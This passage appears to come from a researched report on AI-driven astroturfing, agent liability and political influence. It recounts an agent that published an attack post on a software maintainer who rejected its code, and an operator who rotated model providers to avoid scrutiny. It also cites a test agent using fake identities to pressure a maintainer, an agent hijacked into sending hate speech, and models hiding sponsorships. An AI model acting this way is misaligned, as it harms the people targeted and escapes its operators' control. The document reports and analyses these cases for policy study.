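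The bill became law despite the sign-ins. Nine members of Berg's committee recommended passing it and five opposed it, according to the Washington House of Representatives' *House Bill Report*. In July opponents submitted more than 500,000 signatures for a repeal vote in November 2026, nearly double the number they needed, according to The Spokesman-Review's *WA income tax foes file signatures to get repeal measure on ballot* (2026). Opposition to the tax was therefore large, whatever share of the sign-ins was false. Whoever entered Hunt's name may have hurt the repeal cause by giving the tax's supporters a reason to doubt its real opponents too.

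### Ohio's comments and Britain's Objector

The Ohio case is the least clear. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026), a summary by a journalists' association, describes apparently fake comments that attacked renewable energy and promoted fossil fuels. Some of the named senders had not authorised the comments, and others may not exist. According to the summary, state regulators have done little about the problem. It doesn't identify a sponsor or mention AI, so the case is evidence only of suspected false identities.

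Objector, a British service, openly offers AI to people who want to oppose building projects. The Los Angeles Times reports that it finds grounds for objecting to a local planning application and writes a formal objection. Planning Magazine instead describes a system that automatically sends a citizen's objection to every project under review. A resident who gets help with a letter about the building next door is using AI much as she might use a solicitor, but one who objects automatically to every project may not know what she is opposing. In either case the resident is the principal and has chosen to object, so the service raises concerns about the volume and quality of objections more than about hidden sponsors.

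Open or unremarkable uses like this may be more common than covert campaigns. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* collects 84 possible cases, across 11 jurisdictions, of AI causing a surge in demand on public services. They include public comments and long legal filings, and submissions in one German social court case exceeded 4,000 pages. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* reports that in 87 percent of the cases, people used language models to write plausible legal text cheaply and then submitted it by hand. The researchers found no evidence yet of agents using government websites on their own. Their collection may have missed covert cases, but none of the disputes described here is a counterexample. Where the organisers are known, they are people and companies with an obvious interest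 in the result.

### The disputes compared

| Dispute | Who acted | Is the sponsor known? | Were names used without consent? | Is AI use shown? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern California gas appliance rules | Matt Klink, using CiviClick | No | Disputed; three of the five people who answered the agency denied writing | No; CiviClick denies it | Board rejected the rules 7 to 5 and sent them back to committee |
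| Bay Area air quality rules | Common Sense Coalition, using Speak4 | The organiser is known, but not who funded the emails | Ten people said so | No; the organiser denies it | Elected officials asked prosecutors to investigate |
| North Carolina pipeline | Unnamed groups and an unnamed company acting for Williams, using CiviClick | Yes, Williams | Disputed; people told two commissioners they had sent nothing | No | County board unanimously passed a critical resolution |
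| Washington millionaires tax | Republicans openly urged people to sign in; nobody knows who entered the false names | Not for the false entries | Yes, including a state senator's | No; the tax's supporters suspect automation | The tax became law, and opponents filed signatures for a repeal vote |
| Ohio clean energy | Unknown | No | Alleged | No | Regulators have done little |
| Objector in Britain | Residents using a commercial service | Yes, the resident who objects | Not alleged | Yes, openly | No known effect on a particular decision |

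## Who is answerable when an AI agent acts in politics?

The public knows who ran the Southern California email campaign, but not who paid for it. If an AI agent had written and sent the emails, more companies would have been involved between the client and the recipients, each holding part of the evidence.

### Following one email back to the client

Suppose a councillor receives an email opposing the staircase rule, signed "Maria Lopez, Elm Street". An AI agent wrote and sent it. A consultant set up the agent on a rented server, opened an email account for it and connected it to a commercial language model. His client is Elm Holdings, a shell company owned by the builder with the four lots.

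The town clerk can find out which email provider handled the message from the email's header, a block of technical text that most mail programs hide. The provider has the name and phone number, possibly false, that the consultant gave when he opened the account, and the internet addresses from which the agent logged in. Those addresses belong to the hosting service that rents out the server. The hosting service knows which payment card its customer used, the card issuer knows the consultant's name, and the consultant knows that he works for Elm Holdings. The company's bank probably knows about the builder, because American banks generally have to identify the people who own or control a company that opens an account.

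The clerk can't force any of them to answer. An American prosecutor can subpoena an email or hosting company for an account holder's details, but generally needs a warrant, which requires evidence of a crime, to read the messages. A private person usually has to file a lawsuit first, often against an unnamed "John Doe". Many courts then require some evidence that the claim is sound before they unmask anyone, because the First Amendment protects anonymous political speech. If Maria Lopez is a real resident who never wrote to the council, she may have a claim, and a prosecutor may have a crime to investigate. But if the agent invented her, there may be no victim to sue or go to a prosecutor.

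| Who holds the evidence | What it could show | How the trail can break |
|---|---|---|
| Email provider | Sign-up details, login times and internet addresses | The details are false, or the provider is abroad |
| Hosting service | Payment details, and sometimes the agent's files | The consultant wipes the server, or runs the agent on his own computer |
| Model provider | The instructions and drafts that passed through the model | The provider has deleted them, or the consultant used several providers or a private copy of a model |
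| Consultant | The contract, the client's messages and the agent's settings | He destroys them, or the client gave instructions only by phone |
| Elm Holdings and its bank | Who owns the company and where its money came from | The named owner is a stand-in, or another company |

Investigators usually have to make these requests in order, because they learn from each answer whom to ask next. If the email provider, the host, the card issuer, the consultant and the bank each took six weeks to answer, investigators would identify the builder after 30 weeks, long after the vote. If each request has an 80 percent chance of success, all five succeed only 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). An investigator with a good guess about who is responsible could skip some of these requests.

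The model provider may hold the best evidence of what the consultant asked for, even though it isn't on this path. An agent's instructions reach the model as text, which can leave a record that spoken instructions to a human ghostwriter would not. But providers often delete this text within weeks, and investigators may not learn which provider to ask until they have searched the server.

The consultant could avoid leaving this record by downloading an openly available model and running it on his own computer. That would hide his instructions, but he would still need an email account and a client to pay him, and investigators might identify him through those. Using a foreign host would make him harder to find than using a private model, because an American subpoena generally can't reach a company with no presence in the United States, and a request through the other country's government can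 take many months. Elm Holdings could also hide the builder's identity from the consultant, so that even his honest testimony wouldn't name her.

### How agency law assigns responsibility

Even when everyone in the chain is known, someone must still determine which of them has to answer for the email. For human representatives, agency law often settles this. Suppose the builder hires a lobbyist, who promises the council that the builder will install sprinklers if it drops the staircase rule. The builder may have to honour the promise if she told the lobbyist he could make it (actual authority), or if she led the council to believe that he could (apparent authority). Even if he exceeded his authority, she can become responsible by accepting the deal afterwards (ratification). Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) suggests that courts could ask similar questions about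 companies that offer AI agents to carry out transactions, with the customer as the principal and the company as the agent.

*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, explains that the principal also bears the consequences of an authorised agent's mistakes and of judgment calls she wouldn't have made herself. A human agent remains personally liable for his fraud, even when he acts within his authority. In return for the power to act for her, he owes the principal four main duties: to be loyal, to tell her what she would want to know, to take care, and to obey lawful instructions. He has reasons to comply, since he could lose his income, reputation or freedom if he doesn't.

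An AI agent has none of these things to lose, so the threat of liability can't deter it. Cheong and colleagues also argue that software fails each of the four duties for technical reasons. Two of these failures matter especially for a political campaign.

An agent can't reliably identify who is giving it orders, because it processes all the text it reads in much the same way. Cheong and colleagues cite experiments by Shapira and others in which an impersonator got an agent to send hate speech to its owner's contacts. A rival could similarly hide instructions in a reply to a trade association's agent and get it to send councillors something the association would never have approved. The emails would come from the association's account, and the logs would show that its own agent wrote them.

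An agent's account of its own behaviour is also poor evidence. A language model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. If the property company's managers ask their agent why it wrote to the council, its reply may be convincing but wrong. A court would learn more from the original instructions and a log of each action.

The harder problem for agency law is deciding who fills each role. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier draft of the same argument, considers several arrangements. In one, a literary agency uses AI agents to pitch a new author's book to publishers. The author's legal relationship is with the agency, since software can't make agreements or hold property. If she instead uses an AI tool to update her own blog, there is no legal agent, because the tool acts under her name.

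The same reasoning would distinguish two versions of the staircase campaign. If the builder runs the software herself, she would have written to the council by unusual means. If she hires an advocacy platform that uses AI, the platform is her legal agent and she is its principal. Agency law works reasonably well for tracing both versions back to her, provided that, in the second, someone can prove she hired the platform.

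Cheong and colleagues are also sceptical of *respondeat superior*, the rule that makes an employer liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work. Courts ask whether the conduct was foreseeable and whether the employee was serving a personal purpose. In their example, drunkenness on duty can fall within the scope of a sailor's employment but not a truck driver's. These tests concern human behaviour and motives, so they are hard to apply to software. But a court could hold the operator liable more often for that very reason, because software has no obvious purpose apart from its job.

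### Does the agent also serve its developer?

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent works only for its operator, but its developer has influenced it too. Lee argues that agency law has no adequate way to reason about these shadow principals, and that their presence undermines the law's goals. She would keep agency law and adapt its existing tools to deal with them.

According to Cheong and colleagues, the company that trains the model sets its general behaviour, the host can filter what goes in and out, and the application developer adds instructions that the user never sees. They cite a study of 23 language models making shopping recommendations, in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. The models could do this without lying, by leaving out information or presenting it selectively.

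In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) call software a "double agent" if it appears to serve its user while favouring a developer or advertiser. They expect advertisers to move some spending from websites to AI development, because agents may increasingly browse on people's behalf. Users with money and technical skill can customise their own systems and so resist this influence better than people who use a standard product.

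Their article is about digital markets, and none of this evidence shows a developer steering a political campaign, but the commercial examples suggest how it could happen. Suppose a tenants' group asks an agent to prepare its case against a tax break for data centres, and the company that makes the agent wants the tax break. The agent could produce competent letters that leave out the group's best argument. The group would be the identifiable principal, named on every letter, and would have no reason to suspect that the company had weakened its case. Researchers could look for this by giving several companies' models the same briefs on many issues and checking whether a model's drafts are weaker when its developer has a stake in the issue.

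But not everyone who influences an agent is its principal. A developer that trains its model to refuse to forge letters is not taking a position on staircases. Cheong and colleagues warn against an agent loyal only to its user, because it would carry out harmful orders. If the builder tells an agent to sign residents' names without asking, the developer's restriction may be the only thing protecting the residents. When we ask who influenced a policy, the developer counts as a principal only if the agent is advancing the developer's interest in the outcome.

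### The argument for holding the operator liable

A simpler view is that an AI agent is a tool, and its user is responsible for what it does. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that because humans create agents and assign their tasks, "people have to take responsibility for that". Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, said in the same article that talk of AI "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions that made an incident possible.

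Some legal scholars reach a similar result without calling the agent a mere tool. Gervais and Nay propose treating AI systems as non-personal agents, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Courts could then attribute a system's conduct to identifiable people or institutions, such as its developer, the business that deployed it or its user. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose a legal fiction that would likewise trace blame through a system that acts with much independence but is not a legal person.

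The operator rule has a big practical advantage. Under strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, the person harmed would have to find only one party and would not have to reconstruct how a model reached its decision. The rule would also give the consultant a reason to read the letters before they go out. Without it, knowing less could help his defence.

Cheong and colleagues think liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk, who in their view isn't always the operator. For example, a property company that operates an agent can decide whether to give the agent an email account, but only the developer can retrain the model. Without internal logs, a court may be unable to tell whether a harmful act resulted from careless testing, a known risk that somebody ignored, or a deliberate trade-off. Cheong and colleagues suggest that courts could shift the burden of proof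 to the party that holds the records, or apply strict liability to certain kinds of harm.

Liability is also harder to establish in politics because it usually requires an injured person. Writing to a councillor is lawful, and the residents who lose the second staircase can't sue over the vote. A resident whose name the agent forged has a better claim, but her loss is small. Under a rule that holds the operator liable, a small consultancy could pay a fine while its client keeps the policy. In the 2017 net neutrality case, only the contractors paid, not the broadband companies behind them.

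A proposed US law on consumers' AI agents, S. 5051, leaves open who bears the loss when an authenticated agent acts without authorisation, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The firm gives the example of an agent that is asked for a good hotel in New York and books one far more expensive than the user expected. In that case a court can at least allocate the cost of the hotel, but when an agent acts in politics there may be no financial loss to allocate.

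The European Union's AI Act divides duties among the company that provides the model, the company that builds a system around it, and the organisation that uses the system. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that agents widen the gaps in what each of these parties knows. They call the result a problem of many hands, and doubt that requiring companies to disclose information to one another is enough to solve it. Most of the Act's duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, and those rules will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028. Systems meant to influence elections or referendums are on the high-risk list, but an agent that a company bought to handle building permits probably wouldn't be, even if it started lobbying councillors.

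### Action that nobody ordered

The operator rule is easiest to accept when the operator wanted the emails sent. It is harder to accept for the property company's agent, which opposes the staircase rule in order to speed up permits. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out that computer scientists and lawyers both recognise the underlying problem that instructions never cover everything. An agent told to shorten the permit wait might start a political campaign in the company's name without asking, whereas a human employee would probably ask first.

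The closest well-documented incident took place in software development. In February 2026 an AI agent named MJ Rathbun, using the account crabby-rathbun, proposed a small improvement to the code of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a new system for operating such agents. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, closed the proposal because the project required a human to be involved in new contributions. The agent replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice, as Willison (2026) recorded on February 12.

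At first nobody knew who had set up the agent. Its operator came forward anonymously several days later, and Shambaugh published their account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They said they had given the agent its own accounts on an isolated machine and switched between models from several companies so that no company could see everything it was doing. They usually sent it messages of five to ten words, and when it reported a comment, they often told it to reply without asking them. They said they neither ordered the attack nor read it before it appeared, but they didn't explain why they left the agent running for another six days.

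The operator also published the agent's personality file, a page of plain English with instructions to have strong opinions, not to back down, and to think of itself as a "scientific programming God". It contained no order to attack anyone. The default version of the file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator claimed not to know when some of the more combative lines were added. Shambaugh found clues about where the operator lived and what kind of person they were but chose not to share them, so the operator has still not been publicly identified.

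Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved the post, and a 5 percent chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. The evidence for independent action includes the timing: the proposal, the attack and a later apology all came within a continuous 59-hour stretch, and the long posts followed one another faster than a person could have researched and written them. The operator's statement also used curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts used straight ones.

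These clues are better evidence that software wrote the attack than that nobody asked for it, because an operator can prompt an agent in one sentence and then let it work for hours. Shambaugh had no logs of the private messages between the operator and the agent, and he noted that the operator had reason to play down their role. His 75 percent figure is an informed personal estimate by the target of the attack.

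Shambaugh also thought the answer made little difference to the danger. In an earlier post, he wrote that a few bad actors with many agents could do the same damage as a few badly supervised agents that rewrite their own goals. That is true for a person whose reputation is under attack, but the difference matters to a council trying to work out whose interests lie behind 600 emails. The council can ask what a person who gave the order stood to gain, whereas a plan the agent improvised may not reflect what anyone wants.

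In August 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government body, reported that an agent under test had used fake online identities to press a real software maintainer to accept its code. In both incidents, as in the staircase case, a person stood in the way of an agent's task and the agent put pressure on that person, although neither incident was a policy campaign. A councillor who can delay a permit is in a similar position to the maintainer.

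There seems to be no public record of an AI agent starting a policy campaign that no human had ordered. This offers limited reassurance, because such a campaign would look much like any other from outside, and its operator might call it deliberate or never notice it. Agents do contact strangers unprompted. Fast Company describes an agent that emailed a Cambridge philosopher, Henry Shevlin, about one of his recent papers. A Stanford student, Alexander Yue, came forward as its creator after most of a month. In this case and MJ Rathbun's, outsiders learned about the operator because the operator chose to speak, so neither case tested whether a subpoena would have identified the operator.

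Even if nobody ordered MJ Rathbun's attack, the operator chose to give the agent a blog, write or accept its personality file, and tell it not to ask for approval. When the agent reported the angry response, the operator told it to be more professional and kept it running. A court could find the operator negligent without deciding that they wanted the attack.

### Companies with no human owner

The chain might also end at a company that nobody owns. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), the American law professor Shawn Bayern described how to create one. The founder forms a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members. She signs an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular program decides, then resigns as the only member. The program now controls the company, which can still own property, sign contracts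 and go to court. The software acts through the company, which is a legal person, without becoming one itself.

Many LLC statutes dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, such as 90 days. Bayern argued that a widely used model statute lets the founder override this rule in the operating agreement. American courts don't appear to have tested the idea, and a judge might well decide that legislators never meant to allow it.

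Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, took the possibility seriously and thought it dangerous. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argued that companies controlled by software would do best in crime and other antisocial work, where having no human to punish is an advantage. A legal identity would also help the software hide that it was software. LoPucki doubted that any one government could prevent this. States and countries compete for company registration fees, companies can move to more permissive places, and the authorities often don't know who controls the companies they register.

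His last point is persuasive, but it applies just as well to ordinary shell companies. A builder who wants to hide can already put a stand-in's name on the paperwork, without relying on an untested reading of company law. The main benefit of an ownerless company for her would be that a court would have no current owner to question. But the company would still have a bank account that a court could freeze, a founder who signed the original documents, and a source for its first deposit.

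An ownerless company would be more worrying if it outlasted its founder. Suppose she gives it $1 million and instructs the program running it to oppose building rules in every town it can reach. Ten years later she has died, but the program is still writing to councils. She is still its principal in the sense that she set its goal, but nobody can tell the company to stop or ask her about rules made after her death. If the program can also edit its own instructions, as MJ Rathbun could, it may no longer be pursuing her goal.

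Some American states have responded by denying that AI can be a legal person. Utah passed a law in 2024 that forbids its government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. These laws stop an operator from arguing in its defence that the software is a separate person who should answer for itself. But they don't obviously stop Bayern's method, because the legal person in it is an LLC.

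Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would bar AI systems from owning property or serving as a company's officer, director or manager, and would make a system's owner or user responsible for the harm it causes. A founder could still appoint a human manager who approves whatever the system suggests, and officials would have to discover this to enforce the ban.

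## Does cheap AI concentrate influence or spread it?

Unlike the builder, the residents who want the second staircase can't afford a consultant or a shell company, but they can use much the same language models as she does, often for free. Whether AI concentrates influence depends on which side gains more from it.

### Help that only firms could afford

Suppose a tenant knows that smoke collects in her building's only staircase, but doesn't know which section of the building code the council is amending. A language model can find the section, explain it, and turn her account into a formal objection. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) argues that such help matters because people with direct experience of a problem need to be able to inform decisions about it, but official forums often favour formal reasoning. A resident with dyslexia or limited English could get similar help writing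 a letter she might otherwise never send.

*Puppets or partners?* mostly criticizes campaigns that give people AI-written messages to post, which it calls "cyborg propaganda", but it also presents the case for them. Paid advertising can easily drown out activists who post alone, but if they coordinate, they can pool their influence as workers do in a union. AI drafting could also make a person's influence depend less on her education. If she reviews and changes the draft, she is still one of its authors.

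Some evidence suggests that AI writing has reached less privileged places. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) examined complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Within highly urbanised areas, it estimated that 21.4 percent of complaints from places with lower educational attainment involved AI in the third quarter of 2024, compared with 17.8 percent from places with higher attainment. These are averages for whole areas, so they don't show that the less educated residents were the ones using AI.

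Small charities might benefit too. In the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI outperformed professional canvassers who earned £140 an hour. A charity that could never pay such wages might be able to afford an AI system, although larger charities could buy the same one and compete for the same donors.

AI could weaken the problem Olson identified. No resident with a $50 stake in the staircase rule would pay for a $20,000 campaign. But if an agent could research the rule, write to the councillors and organise a meeting for $40, any one of the 10,000 residents would gain by paying for it alone. Nobody has shown that a whole campaign can be this cheap.

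In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) examined about 2.8 million US federal civil cases and found that the share in which the plaintiff had no lawyer rose from 11.3 percent before ChatGPT's release to 16.9 percent afterwards. In a smaller sample of complaints, those that resembled AI writing cited more law and came disproportionately from people who had not appeared in the sample before. This suggests that AI brought in new litigants as well as helping habitual ones.

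These complaints were no more likely to succeed, and judges dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of the others. AI may not have caused the higher dismissal rate, because people with weak claims may be more likely to use it. The rise in cases without lawyers was also not closely tied to the poorer groups that legal aid usually aims to help. The main difficulty for the equalising argument is that AI made people's documents look more professional without improving their chance of success.

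### Why richer groups may gain more

*Agentic Inequality* compares users of AI agents by whether they have access to one, how good it is, and how many they can run. It predicts that access to basic systems will be broad but that the most valuable uses will remain unequally distributed. A trade association can pay for agents that reason better and connect them to private databases. Even when a model is free to download, running it well takes computing power and engineers.

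Having more agents doesn't always help. *Agentic Inequality* cites research in which the benefit of adding agents fell sharply when the agents were very similar. The hundredth agent to read the staircase rule may find nothing that the first few missed. But a national builders' association could send each of its hundred agents to a different town to do new work. A tenants' group that cares about one town would have no comparable use for a hundred agents, even if it could afford them.

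Contact data is another advantage. Once writing costs almost nothing, a campaign's scarcest resource is real people willing to lend their names. *Puppets or partners?* warns that this scarcity gives organisers a reason to ask supporters about their friends' and neighbours' political leanings and link the answers to voter records. An organisation that already owns a large list, as CiviClick says it does, can start at once, whereas the tenants would have to knock on doors.

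Richer groups also tend to know the officials already, and a tenant can't get that kind of access from better software. *Programmable Participatory Governance* (2026) cites cross-national research that found organised interests over-represented in policymaking in nearly all liberal democracies.

*Puppets or partners?* concludes that coordinated AI messaging would empower ordinary people only under four conditions:

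- Poor groups can use the tools on roughly the same terms as rich ones.
- Participants can see who is directing and funding the campaign, and what it is for.
- They can make substantial changes to the drafts.
- The organiser is identifiable and discloses as much as other political groups that spend similar sums.

The paper argues that commercial platforms fail all four conditions. It relies on promotional material, leaked documents and news reports, which are good evidence about particular companies but not about every platform. A service like Objector, where a resident seeks help with her own objection, comes closer to meeting the conditions.

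Cheap persuasion could also change what the public wants, though this is a more distant concern. In the theoretical model in *Polarization by Design* (2025), a ruling elite benefits from a divided public because the elite can later shift majority opinion more cheaply, and AI speeds up the move towards division. This result applies to societies with a single elite, so it is weak evidence about a council vote in which rival groups compete.

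### A simple contest model

Hackenburg and colleagues describe many decisions about legislation as contests of persuasion between rival parties. Economists often represent a contest with a formula associated with Gordon Tullock, in which each side's share of influence is its effort divided by everyone's effort:

share = own effort / (own effort + opponent's effort)

Suppose the builder's side starts with 90 units of effort and the residents' side with 10, so the residents have 10 percent of the influence. The table uses illustrative numbers to show what happens if AI adds to these efforts or multiplies them.

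| Effect of AI | Builder's effort | Residents' effort | Residents' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Adds 40 to each side | 130 | 50 | 28% |
| Multiplies both sides by 5 | 450 | 50 | 10% |
| Multiplies the builder's by 5 and the residents' by 2 | 450 | 20 | 4% |
| Adds 300 to the builder's and 40 to the residents' | 390 | 50 | 11% |

The residents' share rises whenever their effort grows by a larger percentage than the builder's. In the last row, AI adds more than seven times as much effort for the builder as for the residents, but the residents' share still rises slightly because they started with so little. Evidence that rich groups get more out of AI in absolute terms would therefore not prove that influence is becoming more concentrated.

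AI is likely to add effort when it supplies something a group lacked, such as a competent first draft, and to multiply effort when it makes existing assets more productive, such as a contact list or a team of lobbyists. The difference matters most for people who were silent before, because multiplying zero effort still gives zero. AI probably does some of both, and nobody appears to have measured how much of each it does in a real campaign.

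The model treats influence as divisible, but a vote has a winner, and 28 percent of the influence may achieve nothing if the rule fails three to two. The model also leaves out how the sides respond to each other. *Puppets or partners?* predicts an arms race in which each faction adopts the tools because its opponents have. If both sides double their effort, neither gains influence, but officials have twice as much to read.

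The formula is also unrealistic when only one side takes part, because it gives that side 100 percent whether it spends $10 or $10 million. *Navigating the Lobbying Landscape* (2025) simulates this case more realistically, with a lone lobbyist sending signals to a network of people choosing between two views. The lobbyist could win almost everyone over under some conditions, and the range of those conditions grew in proportion to its budget. If AI lets an opponent take part, it could make more difference than the 28 percent in the table suggests.

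### When officials discount a flooded channel

The most important omission is that officials may stop trusting the channels that AI floods. A councillor who knows that emails are easy to fake will trust sincere ones less. This hurts the residents more than it hurts a builder who can meet her in private.

The model can include this by dividing effort between open channels, such as email and public comments, and private ones, such as meetings. Suppose half of the builder's 90 units are private and all 10 of the residents' units are open. AI then adds 40 units of open effort to each side. If officials multiply open effort by a weight w, which is 1 when they trust it fully and 0 when they ignore it, the residents' share is

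50w / (45 + 85w + 50w)

If officials fully trust open messages, the residents' share is 28 percent, as calculated above. If officials give those messages half their former weight, the share falls to 22 percent. At a tenth, it is about 9 percent, less than the residents had before AI. They are worse off once the weight falls below about 0.12 of its former level, even though AI gave both sides the same amount of help.

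This depends on the builder's private access. If all her effort were open too, discounting would reduce both sides' influence in the same proportion and the residents would keep their 28 percent. The discount therefore favours anyone who has another way to reach the official, rich or not. A tenant who sees her councillor every week at church would also benefit.

Nobody seems to have measured how much officials discount messages because of AI. The EPA already gave almost no weight to the number of copies in a mass campaign before language models existed, so AI could hardly reduce that weight further. Elected officials give such messages more weight, so AI could reduce it more, as the North Carolina commissioners' doubts about the pipeline emails suggest. Federal judges are a poor comparison because, unlike councillors, who can stop reading their messages, they have to rule on each complaint.

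### Agents that speak for people

One response to flooding is to give everyone an agent and limit how much each agent can contribute. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (November 2026), Anthis, Burke and colleagues tested a version of this at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago. They asked 746 Americans to help divide a budget among four priorities in AI policy. On privacy, for example, participants could fund limits on government surveillance or rules requiring companies to get consent before using people's data.

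Each person tried three processes in random order. In one, they joined a text discussion with four AI agents playing other members of the public. In another, an agent interviewed them briefly and then spoke for them in a discussion with other agents. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the budget without discussion. Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for speaking themselves, 6.9 for having an agent speak for them, and 6.1 for the single system. They considered the two discussions about equally fair.

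Agents may therefore be an acceptable substitute when people can't attend, but most participants preferred to speak for themselves. One said their agent had been "steamrolled". None of the participants joined a discussion with other people, so the study can't show how a discussion between agents compares with an ordinary public meeting.

To find out what gives an agent influence, the researchers ran another 5,947 discussions in which AI also played the people being represented. They randomly varied the agents' instructions and measured how closely the final budget matched each simulated person's preferences. Agents had more influence when they were told to write longer messages or be less cooperative, and when they spoke later or asked for specific percentages. Among the models, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least.

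A repeat of the experiment using only Google's Gemini models shows roughly how large these effects are. Final budgets scored 75.0 out of 100 for matching a person's preferences when that person's agent took part, and 68.8 when they came from a discussion of the same topic without that agent, a benefit of 6.2 points. Every extra ten words per message added 0.36 points. If that effect is steady, an agent writing 100 words would gain about 3.4 points over one writing five, more than half the benefit of having an agent there. The least cooperative agents gained about 3.1 points over the most cooperative. The most and least influential Gemini models differed by only 1.3 points.

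In that experiment, knowing how to instruct an agent helped more than having a better agent from the same company. This favours experienced users, but they aren't always rich, and telling an agent to write more takes almost no effort. If everyone did so, much of the advantage would probably disappear and the discussions would get longer. Anthis and colleagues worry that people who learn these tricks could gain undue influence, and 80 percent of the human participants were at least moderately worried about this kind of manipulation.

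An AI system wrote the final budgets in the simulated experiment, so the results show what sways an AI drafter, not what sways a human official. Each person also had only one agent, and each agent was allowed one message per round. A council's inbox has no such limits, so a builder who could send 600 agents would have an advantage that the experiment's design ruled out.

### The AI industry's election spending

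The AI industry has also tried to influence policy by spending money on elections. According to *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a report by Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on political money, AI developers and a few key individuals gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 US midterm elections. These donors have far more reach than ordinary voters, but the public knows who many of them are.

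Much of the money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise unlimited sums to spend on elections independently of candidates. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) used federal filings to trace $125 million given to Leading the Future, which opposes AI rules that it considers harmful to innovation. Donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit at the centre of Public First, a rival network that supports stricter safety rules.

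Outsiders can use the filings to trace the money without a subpoena. Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered* reports that an advocacy group used them to build a public website tracking Leading the Future's spending in each electoral race. By contrast, nobody outside the campaign has been able to identify the client behind the Southern California emails.

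But voters can know who the donor is without knowing what the donor wants. Koltai found that the networks' ads often didn't mention AI. Money from Leading the Future paid for one ad that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior" and another that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting back against MAGA. Public First also funded ads that supported or criticised President Trump depending on the audience.

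Some donors also remain hidden. The nonprofit behind Public First can give money to super PACs without naming its donors. In April 2026, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculated that at least $5.5 million had reached super PACs this way from donors other than Anthropic, which had barred the use of its gift to influence federal elections. Koltai's figures add up to $24.3 million sent this way by November. If Anthropic's condition applied to all its gifts, that money came from unnamed donors.

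It is unclear how much influence the spending bought. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $50.7 million from the two networks in the primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives slightly higher figures for that race, with $15 million from Public First for Bores and $8 million from Leading the Future against him. On those figures, the contest formula would give his side 65 percent of the influence, but he lost. One race with many other causes can't refute the formula, but it is a reminder that money doesn't always translate into influence.

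Win rates are even less informative. Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates and 41 won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Some of the politicians Leading the Future helped also disagree with it. It spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation. A group that mainly wants to prevent new laws may still benefit from access to legislators, since blocking a bill in Congress is much easier than passing one.

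Publicity did put pressure on some donors. After the Bores race, OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's support for Leading the Future, and he backed out of giving it another $25 million, according to NDTV Profit. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, also distanced himself from the group. Employees could not have put the same pressure on a donor whose name they didn't know.

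## What changes when government itself relies on AI?

The campaigns described so far had to persuade officials from outside government. If officials use AI to read public comments and draft rules, whoever controls the software may be able to influence their decisions without contacting them.

### AI in federal rulemaking

In December 2025, more than 100 employees of the US Department of Transportation watched a demonstration of how Gemini, Google's language model, could draft a regulation. According to ProPublica, which reviewed the department's records and interviewed six of its staff, the presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing rules. He entered keywords for a topic suggested by the audience, and Gemini produced something that looked like a proposed rule. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the legal text that would enter the federal code.

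The next month the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes to draft a rule, and that a rule should go from idea to White House review in 30 days. Complex rules can take months or years. "We want good enough," he said, according to notes of the meeting. A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

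Other agencies have similar tools. The Treasury Department has reported a tool that finds regulations to rescind and drafts regulatory documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule, and DOT's plans describe a tool that sorts comments and detects their sentiment (SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026)).

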